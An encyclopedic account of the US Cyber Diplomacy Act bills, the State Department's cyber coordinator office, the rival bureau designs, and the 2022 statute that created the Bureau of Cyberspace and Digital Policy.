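# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Cyber Diplomacy Act and the State Department's Cyber Bureau

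## The closed cyber office and the first bill, 2011 to 2018

US House members introduced a Cyber Diplomacy Act three times, in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Each bill would have given the State Department a permanent office for international cyber policy, led by a Senate-confirmed ambassador. None became law as a stand-alone act. The House passed the 2017 and 2021 bills, but both stalled in the Senate, and the 2019 bill never got a vote of the full House. In April 2022 the department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) on its own authority. That December Congress wrote the bureau into law through State Department provisions attached to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual defense bill that often carries other legislation because it usually passes. The department still divided the bureau when it reorganized in 2025 and 2026.

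Cyber diplomacy covers dealings between governments over conduct in cyberspace, internet governance, cybercrime, data flows and communications technology. The State Department also includes internet freedom and the digital economy, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some of this work resembles arms control, such as a United Nations expert group's 2015 agreement that states should not interfere with one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Some is closer to trade policy, such as resisting foreign rules that make companies store data locally. Much of the dispute after 2017 was about whether cyber diplomacy is mainly like arms control or trade policy, because the answer suggests which under secretary of state should oversee it.

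### What the Senate Foreign Relations Committee controls

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee handles State Department legislation and the department's nominees. Its House counterpart, the Foreign Affairs Committee, has no role in nominations because only the Senate confirms them. The transcript *Business Meeting* (2018) illustrates the Senate committee's routine. On 26 June 2018 the chairman, the Tennessee Republican Bob Corker, had five bills, 11 nominees and a list of Foreign Service officers on the agenda, and the members finished in half an hour. One bill, on security aid to Israel, had more than 60 supporters in the Senate but was held over to the next meeting because a single senator had requested it by letter.

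A State Department authorization act sets the department's structure, powers and duties, while an appropriations act provides its money. Congress had seldom passed an authorization act. Corker led the passage of one in 2016, the first to become law in 14 years, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker Opening Statement at Hearing on 2018 State Department Authorization Bill* (2017).

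Between such acts, members rely on consultation. According to GAO, recent appropriations acts have generally required the department to notify Congress at least 15 days before it spends money on creating, closing, reorganizing or renaming an office. The notice gives members time to object, but the secretary of state does not have to wait for their agreement.

### The coordinator's office and its move

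Secretary of State Hillary Clinton created the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues in February 2011 and put it in the Office of the Secretary, which gave the coordinator the working status of an assistant secretary. No foreign ministry had had such a post before, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's report on the first bill, *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2017* (2018). Christopher Painter, who had worked on cyber policy at the White House and the Justice Department, ran the office for six years. According to Nextgov's *House Votes to Restore Top Cyber Diplomat's Office* (2018), his staff negotiated with Russia and China over rules for state conduct online and reached agreements with Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and more than 20 foreign ministries copied the model. But no statute authorized the office and the Senate did not confirm its head, so a later secretary could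 undo the arrangement as Clinton had made it, without Congress.

Rex Tillerson downgraded the State Department's cyber office within months of becoming secretary in 2017. In July, Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the office would move into the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs, which one critic called a "backwater". The head of the office would report through that bureau and no longer directly to the secretary. The House committee had scheduled a hearing with the office's coordinator for the same month, but cancelled it after the department said the coordinator would not be available.

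In a letter to Corker on 28 August, the State Department (2017) gave formal notice of its plans for nearly seventy special envoys and similar posts, including the cyber coordinator. Tillerson's general complaint was that envoys can bypass the regional and functional bureaus at the department's core. He proposed to abolish the cyber coordinator's title and move 23 positions and $5,497,000 in support costs to the economic bureau.

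The same letter shows what a statute would have changed. Tillerson wrote that the department would ask Congress to repeal the legal provisions behind the posts of envoy to Sudan and South Sudan, representative for Burma and coordinator for international energy affairs. He included no such line for the cyber coordinator because there was no provision to repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *State Department Special Envoy, Representative, and Coordinator Positions* likewise noted that the administration may need Congress to act before it can change a post based in statute.

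Corker was not an obvious defender of the old arrangement. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker Statement on State Department Special Envoy Changes*, the chairman wrote that special envoys had in many cases "done more harm than good", and noted that the committee had voted a month earlier to require Senate confirmation for them. Because his complaint was about posts outside the normal chain of command, he could still have wanted a cyber post within it.

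The department defended the move as a way to join cyber policy with digital economy policy, according to Fine's *State Dept insists cyber a priority despite office closure*. Deputy Secretary John Sullivan told the House committee on 26 September that the department had not yet decided where or at what level to place cyber responsibilities, and that he expected the redesign to raise the role to one needing Senate confirmation. Ed Royce, the California Republican who chaired House Foreign Affairs, reported this testimony to the House in January 2018 with the phrase "interim step", which became the usual summary. Sullivan's words in the committee's report support that summary but do not include the phrase.

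Royce objected to placing the office in an economic bureau. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2017*, he argued that this would limit the department's ability to deal with security, internet access, online human rights and cybercrime, and that it sent the wrong signal to Moscow and Beijing. Royce and Sullivan more or less agreed on the goal, since both spoke of a Senate-confirmed post, but they differed on whether Congress should rely on the department's assurances. By the time the House voted, nearly four months after Sullivan's testimony, the department had made no public move to raise the office's standing.

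The office lost Painter and its standing near the secretary in 2017, but its staff and work continued, so the usual description of it as "closed" needs some qualification. Fidler, in *Year in Review*, dates the closure to July 2017. Yet the office completed recommendations on international cyber policy for the president on 31 May 2018, and department officials told GAO that from mid-2018 it reported informally to the under secretary for arms control. In January 2021 the department's web page *Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues* still listed it among the offices reporting directly to the secretary.

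### H.R. 3776 in the House

Royce introduced H.R. 3776, the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2017, on 14 September 2017, seventeen days after Tillerson's letter. Eliot Engel of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, was the lead co-sponsor. LegiScan's *US HB3776* lists a final total of 26 sponsors, thirteen from each party. Before the quarrel with Tillerson, the House had twice passed a Digital GAP Act, in 2016 and 2017, with a non-binding statement that the department should have an assistant secretary for cyberspace.

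The House committee approved the bill by voice vote on 15 November and reported it to the full House on 3 January 2018. In an accompanying estimate, the Congressional Budget Office said the bill's reporting requirements would cost less than $500,000 over five years. It also relayed the State Department's assurance that the bill would not change the office's current policies and practices. That is hard to reconcile with the bill, which would have taken the office out of the economic bureau's chain of command.

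On 17 January Royce brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and requires approval by two-thirds of those voting. Four members spoke, all in favor, and the House passed it by voice vote. The Senate received it the next day and referred it to Corker's committee.

Tillerson (2018) replied within three weeks, in a letter to Royce dated 6 February. He proposed a Bureau for Cyberspace and the Digital Economy, which would combine the coordinator's office with the economic bureau's office for international communications policy. He conceded the rank, since a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary would lead the bureau. But the assistant secretary would report to the under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment, which kept cyber policy on the economic side of the department. The letter arrived during a House hearing on cyber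 diplomacy at which Painter was a witness, according to Defense One's *State Dept. Reverses Course, Plans to Launch Cyber and Digital Economy Bureau* (2018).

### The Senate committee's substitute

Corker and the committee's senior Democrat, Bob Menendez of New Jersey, worked out a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text. The Senate's printing of the U.S. Congress' *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2017* (2018) contains the House text followed by the substitute, so readers can compare the two clause by clause. The senators also borrowed from Tillerson's plan, so it belongs in the comparison.

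| | House text, January 2018 | Tillerson's plan, February 2018 | Senate committee text, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Office of Cyber Issues | Bureau for Cyberspace and the Digital Economy | Office of Cyberspace and the Digital Economy |
| Head | Rank of ambassador, Senate-confirmed | Assistant secretary, Senate-confirmed | Rank of ambassador, Senate-confirmed |
| Reporting line | Under secretary for political affairs, or higher | Under secretary for economic growth, energy and the environment | Under secretary for political affairs, or higher, for four years; then an "appropriate" under secretary, or higher |
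| Listed tasks | 6 duties | 12 "lines of effort" | 21 duties |

The House list gives the head of the office six duties: serving as the department's principal cyber official and the secretary's adviser, leading the department's cyber diplomacy, promoting an open and secure network, representing the secretary in talks with other agencies, coordinating work across the government, and liaising with outside bodies. The Senate list begins with the same six, slightly changed. The next thirteen follow Tillerson's twelve lines of effort in order and largely in his words, with one item split in two. They run from a "global deterrence framework" and strategies against particular adversaries to radio spectrum and the training of diplomats. The committee added the last two, on international standards and private data.

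The senators changed one of the items they borrowed from Tillerson. He wanted the bureau to fight foreign initiatives that would impose "restrictive localization or privacy requirements" on American businesses. The senators wrote "unreasonable requirements", leaving out privacy, and gave the office a separate duty to advance policies that protect individuals' private data. At the June meeting, Menendez thanked Corker for accepting measures to protect Americans' personal information.

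The committee took much of the job description and most of the name from the department, and the placement from the House. Only the placement had been seriously disputed, and even there the senators compromised somewhat, since after four years a secretary could legally have put the office under the economic under secretary, where Tillerson had wanted it. Nobody explained the time limit at the meeting. Both texts record the view that the office should become a bureau under an assistant secretary, provided that the department's permitted number of assistant secretaries does not rise.

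Elsewhere, the substitute placed fewer demands on the executive branch. The House wanted the text of any cyber arrangement with a foreign government within five days of signature, then a yearly report for up to seven years on whether the parties were keeping to it. The committee instead put cyber agreements under an existing law on reporting international agreements, and asked the president to report when another country broke its commitments. It also dropped the House's statement that victims of malicious cyber activity have a right to take proportionate countermeasures.

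### The Senate calendar

The committee approved the substitute on 26 June by voice vote, with nobody opposed. Corker reported the bill two days later, without a written report, and it became number 495 on the Senate's legislative calendar, the list of measures the Senate may take up. To reach a vote, a bill on the calendar needs either the consent of every senator or a successful motion to proceed, which by custom the majority leader makes. If the Senate had passed the bill, the House would still have had to accept the Senate's wording or negotiate over it.

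Nextgov's *Bill to Reinstate and Elevate Top Cyber Diplomat Advances from Senate Committee* reported in June 2018 that the Senate had no schedule for H.R. 3776. MeriTalk's *House Foreign Affairs Members Introduce Cyber Diplomacy Act* reported the following year that the full Senate had never voted on it. The bill died when the 115th Congress ended in January 2019.

One contemporary report hints at why. When Tillerson announced the new bureau in February, Inside Cybersecurity's *Secretary Tillerson announces plan to establish cyber bureau at State Dept* said the plan "could deflate political momentum" for legislation. That was a forecast, and the committee's unopposed vote four months later counts somewhat against it. By then the plan was in doubt. Mike Pompeo had replaced Tillerson, and according to FCW's *Senate panel votes to revive State cyber office*, the department did not answer the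 publication's questions about the proposal. GAO reported that department officials were drawing up slides that June with four different placements for a cyber bureau. A Senate leader might reasonably have waited to see which one Pompeo chose, but this is conjecture. It is not known whether a senator blocked the bill, the department lobbied against it, or it simply never won floor time.

After the bill died, House drafters apparently began their next version from Corker and Menendez's committee text. Michael McCaul and Engel's draft for the next Congress, the *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2019* (U.S. Congress, 2019), bears the file tag "115H3776RS", which denotes H.R. 3776 as reported in the Senate.

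## Rival designs and the opening of the bureau, 2019 to April 2022

McCaul and Engel introduced their draft in January 2019 as H.R. 739. Democrats had just taken control of the House, so Engel now chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee and McCaul was its senior Republican. Over the next two years the argument shifted from the rank of the cyber office to its scope. The State Department accepted that cyber diplomacy deserved a bureau and a Senate-confirmed head, but it planned to limit the bureau to security and leave the digital economy and online human rights to other bureaus. The bill's sponsors wanted all three under one official.

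H.R. 739 would have set up an Office of International Cyberspace Policy, led by someone with the rank of ambassador. The draft lists 21 duties for that person. The list is nearly the same as the one Corker's committee had approved in 2018, except that the House drafters dropped the duty to protect private data and added one to consult other agencies. CyberScoop's *Congress again wants the State Department to pay more attention* reported that the head would answer directly to the secretary or deputy secretary of state. The draft includes that arrangement only in a non-binding "sense of Congress", while its binding clause kept the Senate committee's four-year compromise on the reporting line.

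Engel's committee took up the bill on 7 March 2019 in a batch of five measures, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2019), and approved it by voice vote.

### A bureau for security alone

In early June 2019 the department notified Congress that it intended to create a Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies (CSET). Pompeo had signed a memo to establish such a bureau the previous summer, according to CyberScoop's *State Department proposes new $20.8 million cybersecurity bureau*. The plan would have merged the cyber coordinator's office with a small office on emerging security challenges in the department's arms control bureau, creating a bureau with a staff of 80. An ambassador-at-large, a Senate-confirmed diplomat responsible for a subject rather than a country, would have led the bureau.

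| | H.R. 739 | The department's plan |
|---|---|---|
| International cybersecurity | New office | New bureau |
| Security side of emerging technologies | Not listed | New bureau |
| Digital economy and internet governance | New office | Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs |
| Internet freedom | New office | Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor |
| Reporting line | Under secretary for political affairs, or higher, for four years | Under secretary for arms control and international security |

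Engel placed a hold on the notification on 4 June. Such a hold is a request to wait and has no legal force, but departments usually respect it because they need the same committees for other business. The Hill's *House Democrat places hold on State Department’s move to establish cyber bureau* reports that Engel objected that the department had "plowed ahead" with a narrow bureau while Congress was working on a broad one, and that he promised to keep the hold until Pompeo's staff negotiated. McCaul did not join the criticism, and a spokesperson said only that he looked forward to working with the administration and both chambers on the best structure.

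The hold worked for a time. In the speech *Cyberspace Security Diplomacy*, Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary for international security and nonproliferation, said that eleven months after the notice the department was still waiting for Congress to agree (Ford, 2020).

### The case for each design

Ford also made the fullest case for a security bureau, in an October 2020 paper that started from the claim that the worst conduct online is deliberate state policy (Ford, 2020). The Obama administration had set up a communications link with Moscow in 2013 for cyber incidents. Ford thought the link was useful in a crisis, but argued that it could not have stopped Russia's interference in the 2016 election, because the interference was deliberate. Ford also expected little from treaties, because any definition of a cyber weapon would either ban ordinary civilian technology or miss whole categories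 of weapon, and nobody had devised a way to verify a ban.

That leaves deterrence, which takes a lot of diplomatic work. Governments have to agree on what responsible conduct is, establish who broke the rules, and persuade others to join in the response. In his speech, Ford gave the example of an October 2019 attack on websites and television stations in the country of Georgia. The United States publicly blamed a unit of Russian military intelligence, seventeen other countries also issued statements, and the European Union condemned the attack. Specialists who work on this full-time, alongside the department's arms control staff, might well do it better than a bureau that also has to follow digital trade. *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (Bugos, 2021) quotes remarks in which Ford made a similar argument about expertise for artificial intelligence, quantum science and hypersonic systems.

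The case for a broad bureau is that other governments do not keep these subjects apart. For example, Ford himself, in his paper, accused Russia and China of using proposals for cyber "arms control" to legitimize controls over political content online. An American diplomat who receives such a proposal has to judge both a security question and a human rights question. H.R. 739 likewise listed together the commitments that the United States should seek from other countries, including commitments not to steal trade secrets, damage critical infrastructure or require local storage of data, and to protect human rights online.

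Painter, the former coordinator, welcomed the new attention to cybersecurity but told CyberScoop that the department's "balkanized" approach would cause turf battles at home and confuse foreign partners. A former House staffer wrote in CyberScoop that the plan might be worse than Tillerson's because it would separate the cyber and digital economy staffs, which were then both in the economic bureau. In practice, the coordinator's office had already gradually moved away from that bureau and toward the arms control side.

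Both designs leave the department with conflicts between security, trade and rights, but the head of a single, broad bureau can settle most of them. Under the department's plan, a dispute between the security and economic staffs would have had to go up through two under secretaries and, if they disagreed, to the deputy secretary or the secretary. This seems the strongest argument for the broad design, at least for subjects such as telecommunications equipment, where the commercial and security questions are hard to separate. It is weaker for work such as attributing an attack, which needs little from trade specialists.

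### The audits and Pompeo's approval

Engel and McCaul asked GAO to examine how the department had developed its plan. For a report published in September 2020, GAO interviewed officials at the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, all of which work with the State Department on cyber issues. Officials from all six said that the State Department had not involved them and that they had not known of the plan. Some of the agencies had a practical interest in it. Commerce's standards institute, for example, was working with both the coordinator's office and the economic bureau to promote its cybersecurity guidance abroad.

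The department rejected GAO's recommendation to consult these six agencies. It replied that the reorganization was an internal matter and that it knew of no case in which they had consulted it before reorganizing their own cyber offices. That was a fair point about how agencies usually behave, but one of the department's stated reasons for the new bureau was better coordination with other national security agencies, which gave it a particular reason to consult them.

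For its second report, in January 2021, GAO asked the department for the analysis behind its plan and received a set of slides, a decision memo from June 2018 and some related correspondence. The slides set out four options: put all cyber and digital policy under the under secretary for economic growth, the one for political affairs, or the one for arms control, or divide it between the economic and arms control under secretaries. The department chose to divide it, although its own slides warned that this could make it harder to coordinate and to reach a single position. According to GAO, the memo did not address how the department would deal with those problems, and neither the memo nor the slides contained analysis to support the proposed staff and budget. The memo also differed from the plan Congress received a year later on which offices would merge and on the bureau's mission.

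In a written reply printed with GAO's report, the department said the coordinator's office had reported to the under secretary for arms control since mid-2018 without coordination problems. GAO could not confirm this with the other bureaus because the department had not given it contacts there.

These reports damaged the plan but gave its opponents limited evidence against the design itself. GAO examined how the department had made its decision and did not compare the likely results of a security bureau and a broad one. Nobody had asked the sponsors of H.R. 739, who had requested the audits, for data supporting the office they proposed. The most useful evidence against the plan is the department's own list of drawbacks.

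Outside advice was divided too. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and officials that Congress had set up to propose a cyber strategy, recommended that the department create a bureau with the CSET name. Its head would report to the under secretary for political affairs or someone higher, as in H.R. 739. Four months later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a bureau of the same name that would report to the under secretary for arms control, as the department had planned. GAO's reports cite both recommendations in a footnote. Miller and Izaguirre (2023), in *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*, wrote that the Solarium recommendation gave the department's effort momentum. It may have built momentum for the general idea of a bureau, though the commission disagreed with the department on where to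 put it.

Pompeo approved CSET on 7 January 2021, thirteen days before the administration left office. The State Department's *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021) cited the growing challenge from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason. Senators Angus King and Ben Sasse and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin criticized the department for acting in the administration's last days, according to MeriTalk. Gallagher and Langevin had served on the Solarium Commission, so the critics included people who wanted a cyber bureau. When GAO published its second report on 28 January, the department had still not created one.

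### H.R. 1251

McCaul introduced a third Cyber Diplomacy Act, H.R. 1251, on 23 February 2021, with Gregory Meeks of New York, Engel's successor as chairman. The committee approved an amended text two days later. On 19 April the House debated it under suspension of the rules, and only Meeks and McCaul spoke. Both cited the recent SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence had entered American government networks through a software supplier. Although McCaul was sponsoring the broad design, he argued for it largely on security grounds, praising President Biden's sanctions on Russia and adding, "That is what this office is really all about."

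Bob Good, a Virginia Republican, then demanded a recorded vote, which the chair postponed. On 20 April the House cancelled the postponed vote and passed H.R. 1251 in a package of fifteen bills and one resolution instead of voting on it separately. The Senate referred the bill to the Foreign Relations Committee on 22 April, the last action that LegiScan's *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2021* (2021) lists.

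The *Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2021* (2021), as printed in the Congressional Record, would have established a Bureau of International Cyberspace Policy, which would have ranked above the "office" proposed in the earlier bills. The president would have appointed its head, with the rank of ambassador, subject to Senate confirmation. The list of duties grew to 23, still including deterrence, cross-border data flows and freedom of speech online, and now also helping civilians and companies withstand cyber threats. The bill would also have set up a committee of senior officials from across the department to meet on cyber policy at least once a quarter.

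The drafters changed the reporting line more than anything else. The head of the bureau would have reported to the under secretary for political affairs, or someone higher, for one year instead of four. After that the secretary could move the bureau under a different under secretary, but at least 15 days beforehand would have had to consult the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees and give them:

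- notice that the secretary had sought the views of other federal agencies and of the parts of the department that deal with cyber policy, including those under five named under secretaries;
- a description of the new reporting line, with the "data and evidence" behind it;
- a plan showing how the change would help the head of the bureau do the job, including its security, economic and human rights sides.

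The first two requirements closely match GAO's two complaints about CSET, and the drafters probably took them from there. After the first year, the bill would have barred a secretary from moving the bureau without giving reasons. A secretary who had consulted widely and written a decent justification could still have moved it over the committees' objections.

### Blinken's review and the new bureau

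Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, inherited an approved plan for a bureau that did not yet exist. In March 2021 a department spokesperson told Bugos that Blinken was reviewing the bureau's mission, scope and placement, and that the department was committed to having one. In May and June department officials met senior officials from Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The department also assessed gaps in staff and skills. GAO later recorded both of its recommendations as implemented.

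Some outside experts disliked both proposed designs. In August 2021 a commentary from the think tank CNAS (2021) agreed that Pompeo's plan had focused too narrowly on security, but argued against a single bureau for all technology issues. It was responding to Ferial Ara Saeed's proposal to put all technology policy under a new under secretary.

Blinken announced the decision that autumn at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's training school. Jennifer Bachus, the bureau's first senior official, described it in *New Bureau, New Cyber Priorities in Foreign Affairs*, an interview with AFSA, the diplomats' professional association. She said Blinken's team chose a bureau that would cover national security, economics and human rights, the scope the House sponsors had wanted, and would report to the deputy secretary of state for its first year. Because the deputy secretary outranks the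 under secretaries, this avoided the old quarrel over which under secretary should oversee the bureau, but the arrangement was promised for only one year.

The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in April 2022 with three policy units:

- International Cyberspace Security handles the rules for state conduct online and the talks about them. Michele Markoff, a veteran of the subject, led it at first.
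- International Information and Communications Policy works on telecommunications networks, including 5G, and on the security of their suppliers. Stephen Anderson was its acting head.
- Digital Freedom deals with privacy, human rights and civic participation online, under an acting coordinator, Blake Peterson.

Bachus, a career diplomat and former deputy head of the embassy in Prague, ran the bureau as principal deputy assistant secretary until the Senate could confirm an ambassador-at-large, according to the launch statement that HSToday printed. A fourth unit handled planning, communications and foreign assistance programs.

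Two of the three policy units in Blinken's bureau covered work that Pompeo's plan had left elsewhere, so Miller and Izaguirre understated the change when they wrote that the Biden administration kept the responsibilities of Pompeo's bureau "mostly the same". Digital Freedom was the smallest of the three units, and its head ranked below the heads of the other two. Blinken also left some of the work to other bureaus. Bachus said that the human rights bureau would remain the hub for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, with the new bureau in support. The department's law enforcement bureau continued to lead the work against cybercrime, which H.R. 1251 had listed among the subjects that its proposed bureau would lead.

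The staff came from three existing teams. Powers reported in *State Department launches new cyber bureau* that Biden had asked Congress for $37 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2023 and that the department hoped to hire 50 more people. In July Bachus said the bureau needed 40 to 50 more people and that hiring was going more slowly than it might like. Diplomats on temporary assignments provided some of the early help.

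In creating the bureau, Blinken acted on the department's own authority, as Clinton had in 2011, and gave the bureau a different name and reporting line from those in H.R. 1251. That bill is often credited with creating the bureau, but it had been in the Senate committee for almost a year when the bureau opened. Part of the confusion comes from provisions, loosely called the Cyber Diplomacy Act, that Congress enacted in December 2022, eight months after the opening. Miller and Izaguirre, for instance, wrote that the defense act for 2023 "included the Cyber Diplomacy Act".

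## How the bureau was written into law, 2022

Three months after the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened, the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee set out to write it into statute. The executive branch had created the bureau on its own authority. The leaders wrote a general State Department authorization bill with a section on the bureau, instead of using H.R. 1251, which had been in their committee since April 2021.

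Menendez, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced S. 4653 on 28 July 2022 with James Risch of Idaho, the committee's senior Republican. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of State Authorization Act of 2022* (2022), covers cyber diplomacy in the nine sections of its Title V. The Senate referred it to the same committee.

Meeks introduced a House counterpart, H.R. 8788, on 9 September. The cyber bureau provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Department of State Authorization Act of 2022* (2022) are closer to H.R. 1251 than to the Senate bill. They list 23 duties, create a committee of senior officials that meets quarterly, and fix the bureau's reporting line for one year.

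Neither bill became law on its own. Congress passed the final version as Division I of the NDAA for fiscal year 2023, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022 as Public Law 117-263. The Senate's Title V became Title XCV to fit the defense act's numbering. It is unclear what the full Foreign Relations Committee did with S. 4653, but the text changed in several places before December.

### A State Department bill on a defense bill

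The most likely reason for using the NDAA is that it had worked a year earlier. The amendment history of *Organization of Department of State*, the U.S. Code section that now contains the bureau, shows that Congress amended the section through the defense act of December 2021, seven months before Menendez and Risch introduced their bill, and again through the defense acts of 2022 and 2023. By contrast, H.R. 3776 had died on the Senate calendar in 2019, and H.R. 1251 had never left the committee. A State Department bill that needs its own time on the Senate floor can fail without anyone voting against it, whereas the NDAA gets floor time nearly every year.

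Provisions passed this way get less scrutiny because members vote on the defense bill as a whole. In a print of that bill dated 6 December 2022, the U.S. Congress' *Department of State Authorization Act of 2022* (2022) begins on page 3,587, and the section on the cyber bureau begins on page 3,700.

It also gives other agencies and committees a chance to ask for changes, and the differences between S. 4653 and the December print suggest that some of them did. The Senate bill required the head of the bureau to "lead" the government's work on deterring cyberattacks, but the final text changes "lead" to "support". The head must now work with the Commerce Department on radio spectrum. A new paragraph requires the head to coordinate with Commerce, Homeland Security and any other agency that the National Cyber Director, a White House official, considers appropriate. Another provides that the section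 does not alter any other agency's existing powers. The final text also confines the head's duties to the State Department's "diplomatic and foreign policy mission".

All of these edits protect other agencies' jurisdiction, though it is not known who asked for them. The statute now names Commerce and Homeland Security, two of the six agencies the department had left out of its planning under Pompeo, as agencies the bureau must coordinate with.

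### What section 9502 sets up

Section 9502 of the act adds subsection (i) to section 2651a of title 22 of the U.S. Code. The new subsection establishes the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy within the State Department. The president appoints the head of the bureau, who holds the rank and status of ambassador, and the Senate must confirm the appointment.

That sentence is the main legal gain since 2017, when Tillerson could downgrade the cyber office without asking Congress to repeal anything. A secretary who wants to abolish the bureau now needs a new law. But the section sets no deadline for a nomination, no minimum staff and no budget, so a secretary could still let the bureau shrink a good deal.

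The section then lists twenty "principal duties and responsibilities" of the head of the bureau:

- **Standing and coordination (four duties).** The head is the department's principal cyber official and the secretary's adviser, leads the department's cyber diplomacy, represents the secretary in talks with other agencies, and works with them to carry out cyber strategy.
- **Security (four).** These are deterrence, diplomatic responses to major cyber incidents, protection of telecommunications networks from foreign threats, and support for the Global Engagement Center, the department's office against foreign disinformation.
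- **Economics and technology (four).** The head promotes a favorable environment for technology investment, cross-border data flows, American interests in radio spectrum, and international technical standards.
- **Open networks and rights (three).** One of these is to protect human rights online. The other two overlap, since both include promoting secure communications infrastructure in the same words.
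- **Outreach and training (four).** The head leads talks with foreign governments, deals with companies and civil society, helps other countries build their cyber capacity, and trains American diplomats.
- **Anything else (one).** The head takes on other matters that the secretary assigns.

Some of the wording comes from the Senate committee's 2018 text, including the head's duty to combat foreign initiatives that would impose "unreasonable requirements" on American businesses. The list also puts security, economic and human rights work under one official, which settles the argument over scope in favor of the House sponsors.

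None of the twenty duties mentions artificial intelligence. The secretary can still assign the subject to the bureau under the last item, or under the clause on cyber diplomacy, which covers "other issues that the Secretary has assigned". A later secretary can take it away without changing the list.

The secretary may also hire up to 25 people for cyber positions in the bureau outside the usual rules for competitive appointments and pay. Their salaries may not exceed level IV of the federal executive pay scale, the rate that the U.S. Code sets for assistant secretaries of state. S. 4653 did not limit the number of hires or their pay. The hires allowed under the final version could provide at most about half to five-eighths of the extra staff that Bachus had said the bureau needed.

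### The reporting line

The rule on the reporting line is that the head of the bureau "shall report to the Deputy Secretary of State". An exception follows. The head may instead report to an under secretary, or to another official who ranks above the under secretaries, if the secretary of state does two things at least 15 days before the change:

- consults the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees;
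- sends them a report that justifies the new structure and includes a plan showing how it will help the head carry out the listed duties, including the security, economic and human rights sides of cyber diplomacy.

The report must also indicate that the secretary has consulted other federal agencies involved in international cyber policy and the department's own offices that deal with it. The clause lists six under secretaries whose staff the secretary must consult, the most the law allows the department to have.

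These steps are compulsory. The secretary has to consult the committees but does not need their agreement. The clause sets no standard for the justification. H.R. 1251 and H.R. 8788 had both called for "data and evidence", but the U.S. Senate bill left those words out, and the final text followed the Senate bill. A thin report might therefore satisfy the letter of the law, and the clause provides no penalty if the secretary sends none. The committees would have to rely on their usual means of pressure, such as holds and delays to nominees.

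The 15-day wait resembles the notice period already in recent appropriations acts. The clause adds requirements for the report's content, and it stays in force without Congress renewing it each year.

The clause forbids placing the office inside the economic bureau, as Tillerson did in 2017, even with a report, because that bureau's assistant secretary ranks below the under secretaries. That placement was the worst demotion the office had suffered. After consultation and a report, a secretary can still put the office under the economic under secretary, as in Tillerson's revised plan of 2018, or under the under secretary for arms control, as in Pompeo's plan. The House sponsors had spent years opposing both of these placements.

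Congress had written firmer reporting rules for other officials in the same section of the U.S. Code. The department's coordinator for counterterrorism "shall report directly to the Secretary of State", and so must the coordinator for HIV/AIDS. Neither provision has an exception like the one for the cyber bureau. The counterterrorism coordinator also oversees the resources for that work, a power missing from the cyber bureau's list.

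There is a reasonable case for the Senate's looser rule. Blinken's team had promised the deputy secretary arrangement for only one year, and nobody yet knew how well it would work. A deputy secretary has many other responsibilities and may have little time for a specialized bureau. The House bill would have kept the bureau's head under the deputy secretary for a year after enactment before the secretary could use the notice procedure. The Senate's version allowed a move at any time, but it also made the deputy secretary the permanent default, so the arrangement continues after the promised year unless a secretary changes it.

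### Whether a secretary may move units out

The reporting-line clause concerns which official the head of the bureau reports to. It does not cover moving staff or offices from the bureau to another part of the department. Anyone arguing that the law prevents such a move has to rely on the list of duties.

The argument would be that the head cannot execute work required by statute after losing the staff for it. Under the statute, the head's principal duties "shall be" those on the list, and one is to "lead, coordinate, and execute" the department's cyber diplomacy, including work on data flows, internet governance and technical standards. The secretary has a general power to exercise the authority of any official in the department, but the U.S. Code qualifies it with the words "except as provided in this section". The list of duties is in that same section, so it arguably limits the power.

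The duties paragraph begins by saying that the head shall perform "such duties" as the secretary prescribes, which seems to give the secretary discretion. Congress assigned the listed duties to the bureau's head and did not name any units that the bureau must contain. Many of the duties are to "promote" or "support" something, which an official with a small staff can do, and the head is to lead cyber diplomacy "in coordination with other relevant bureaus and offices". The secretary may also delegate the department's functions to other officers unless a law specifies otherwise.

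Congress had given some of this work to more than one office. The same section of the Code makes an assistant secretary for economic matters responsible for "international data privacy and innovation policies", while the cyber list also includes data privacy. When Congress passed the act, the law enforcement bureau already led on cybercrime, rather than Blinken's cyber bureau. Not every related office sat inside the cyber bureau on the day the law took effect, so it would be hard to claim that the list requires this.

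Section 9502 does not expressly forbid a secretary to move units out of the bureau, and for any single transfer the replies to the argument from the list seem stronger. That argument gains force as more units leave, because at some point the head could no longer really lead the work. The statute does not define that point. Its drafters concentrated on which senior official should oversee the bureau, the question that had divided people since 2017, and left the bureau's internal structure to the secretary.

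### Policy, strategy and staff

The other sections of Title XCV give the bureau a policy to carry out and the department some programs to support it. Section 9501 makes it US policy to promote an open and secure internet under the "multi-stakeholder model", in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society share in running the internet. It also lists eight commitments that the president "shall strive" to secure from other countries, wording that leaves nearly everything to the president's judgment. Like the list in H.R. 739, the commitments mix security, trade and human rights.

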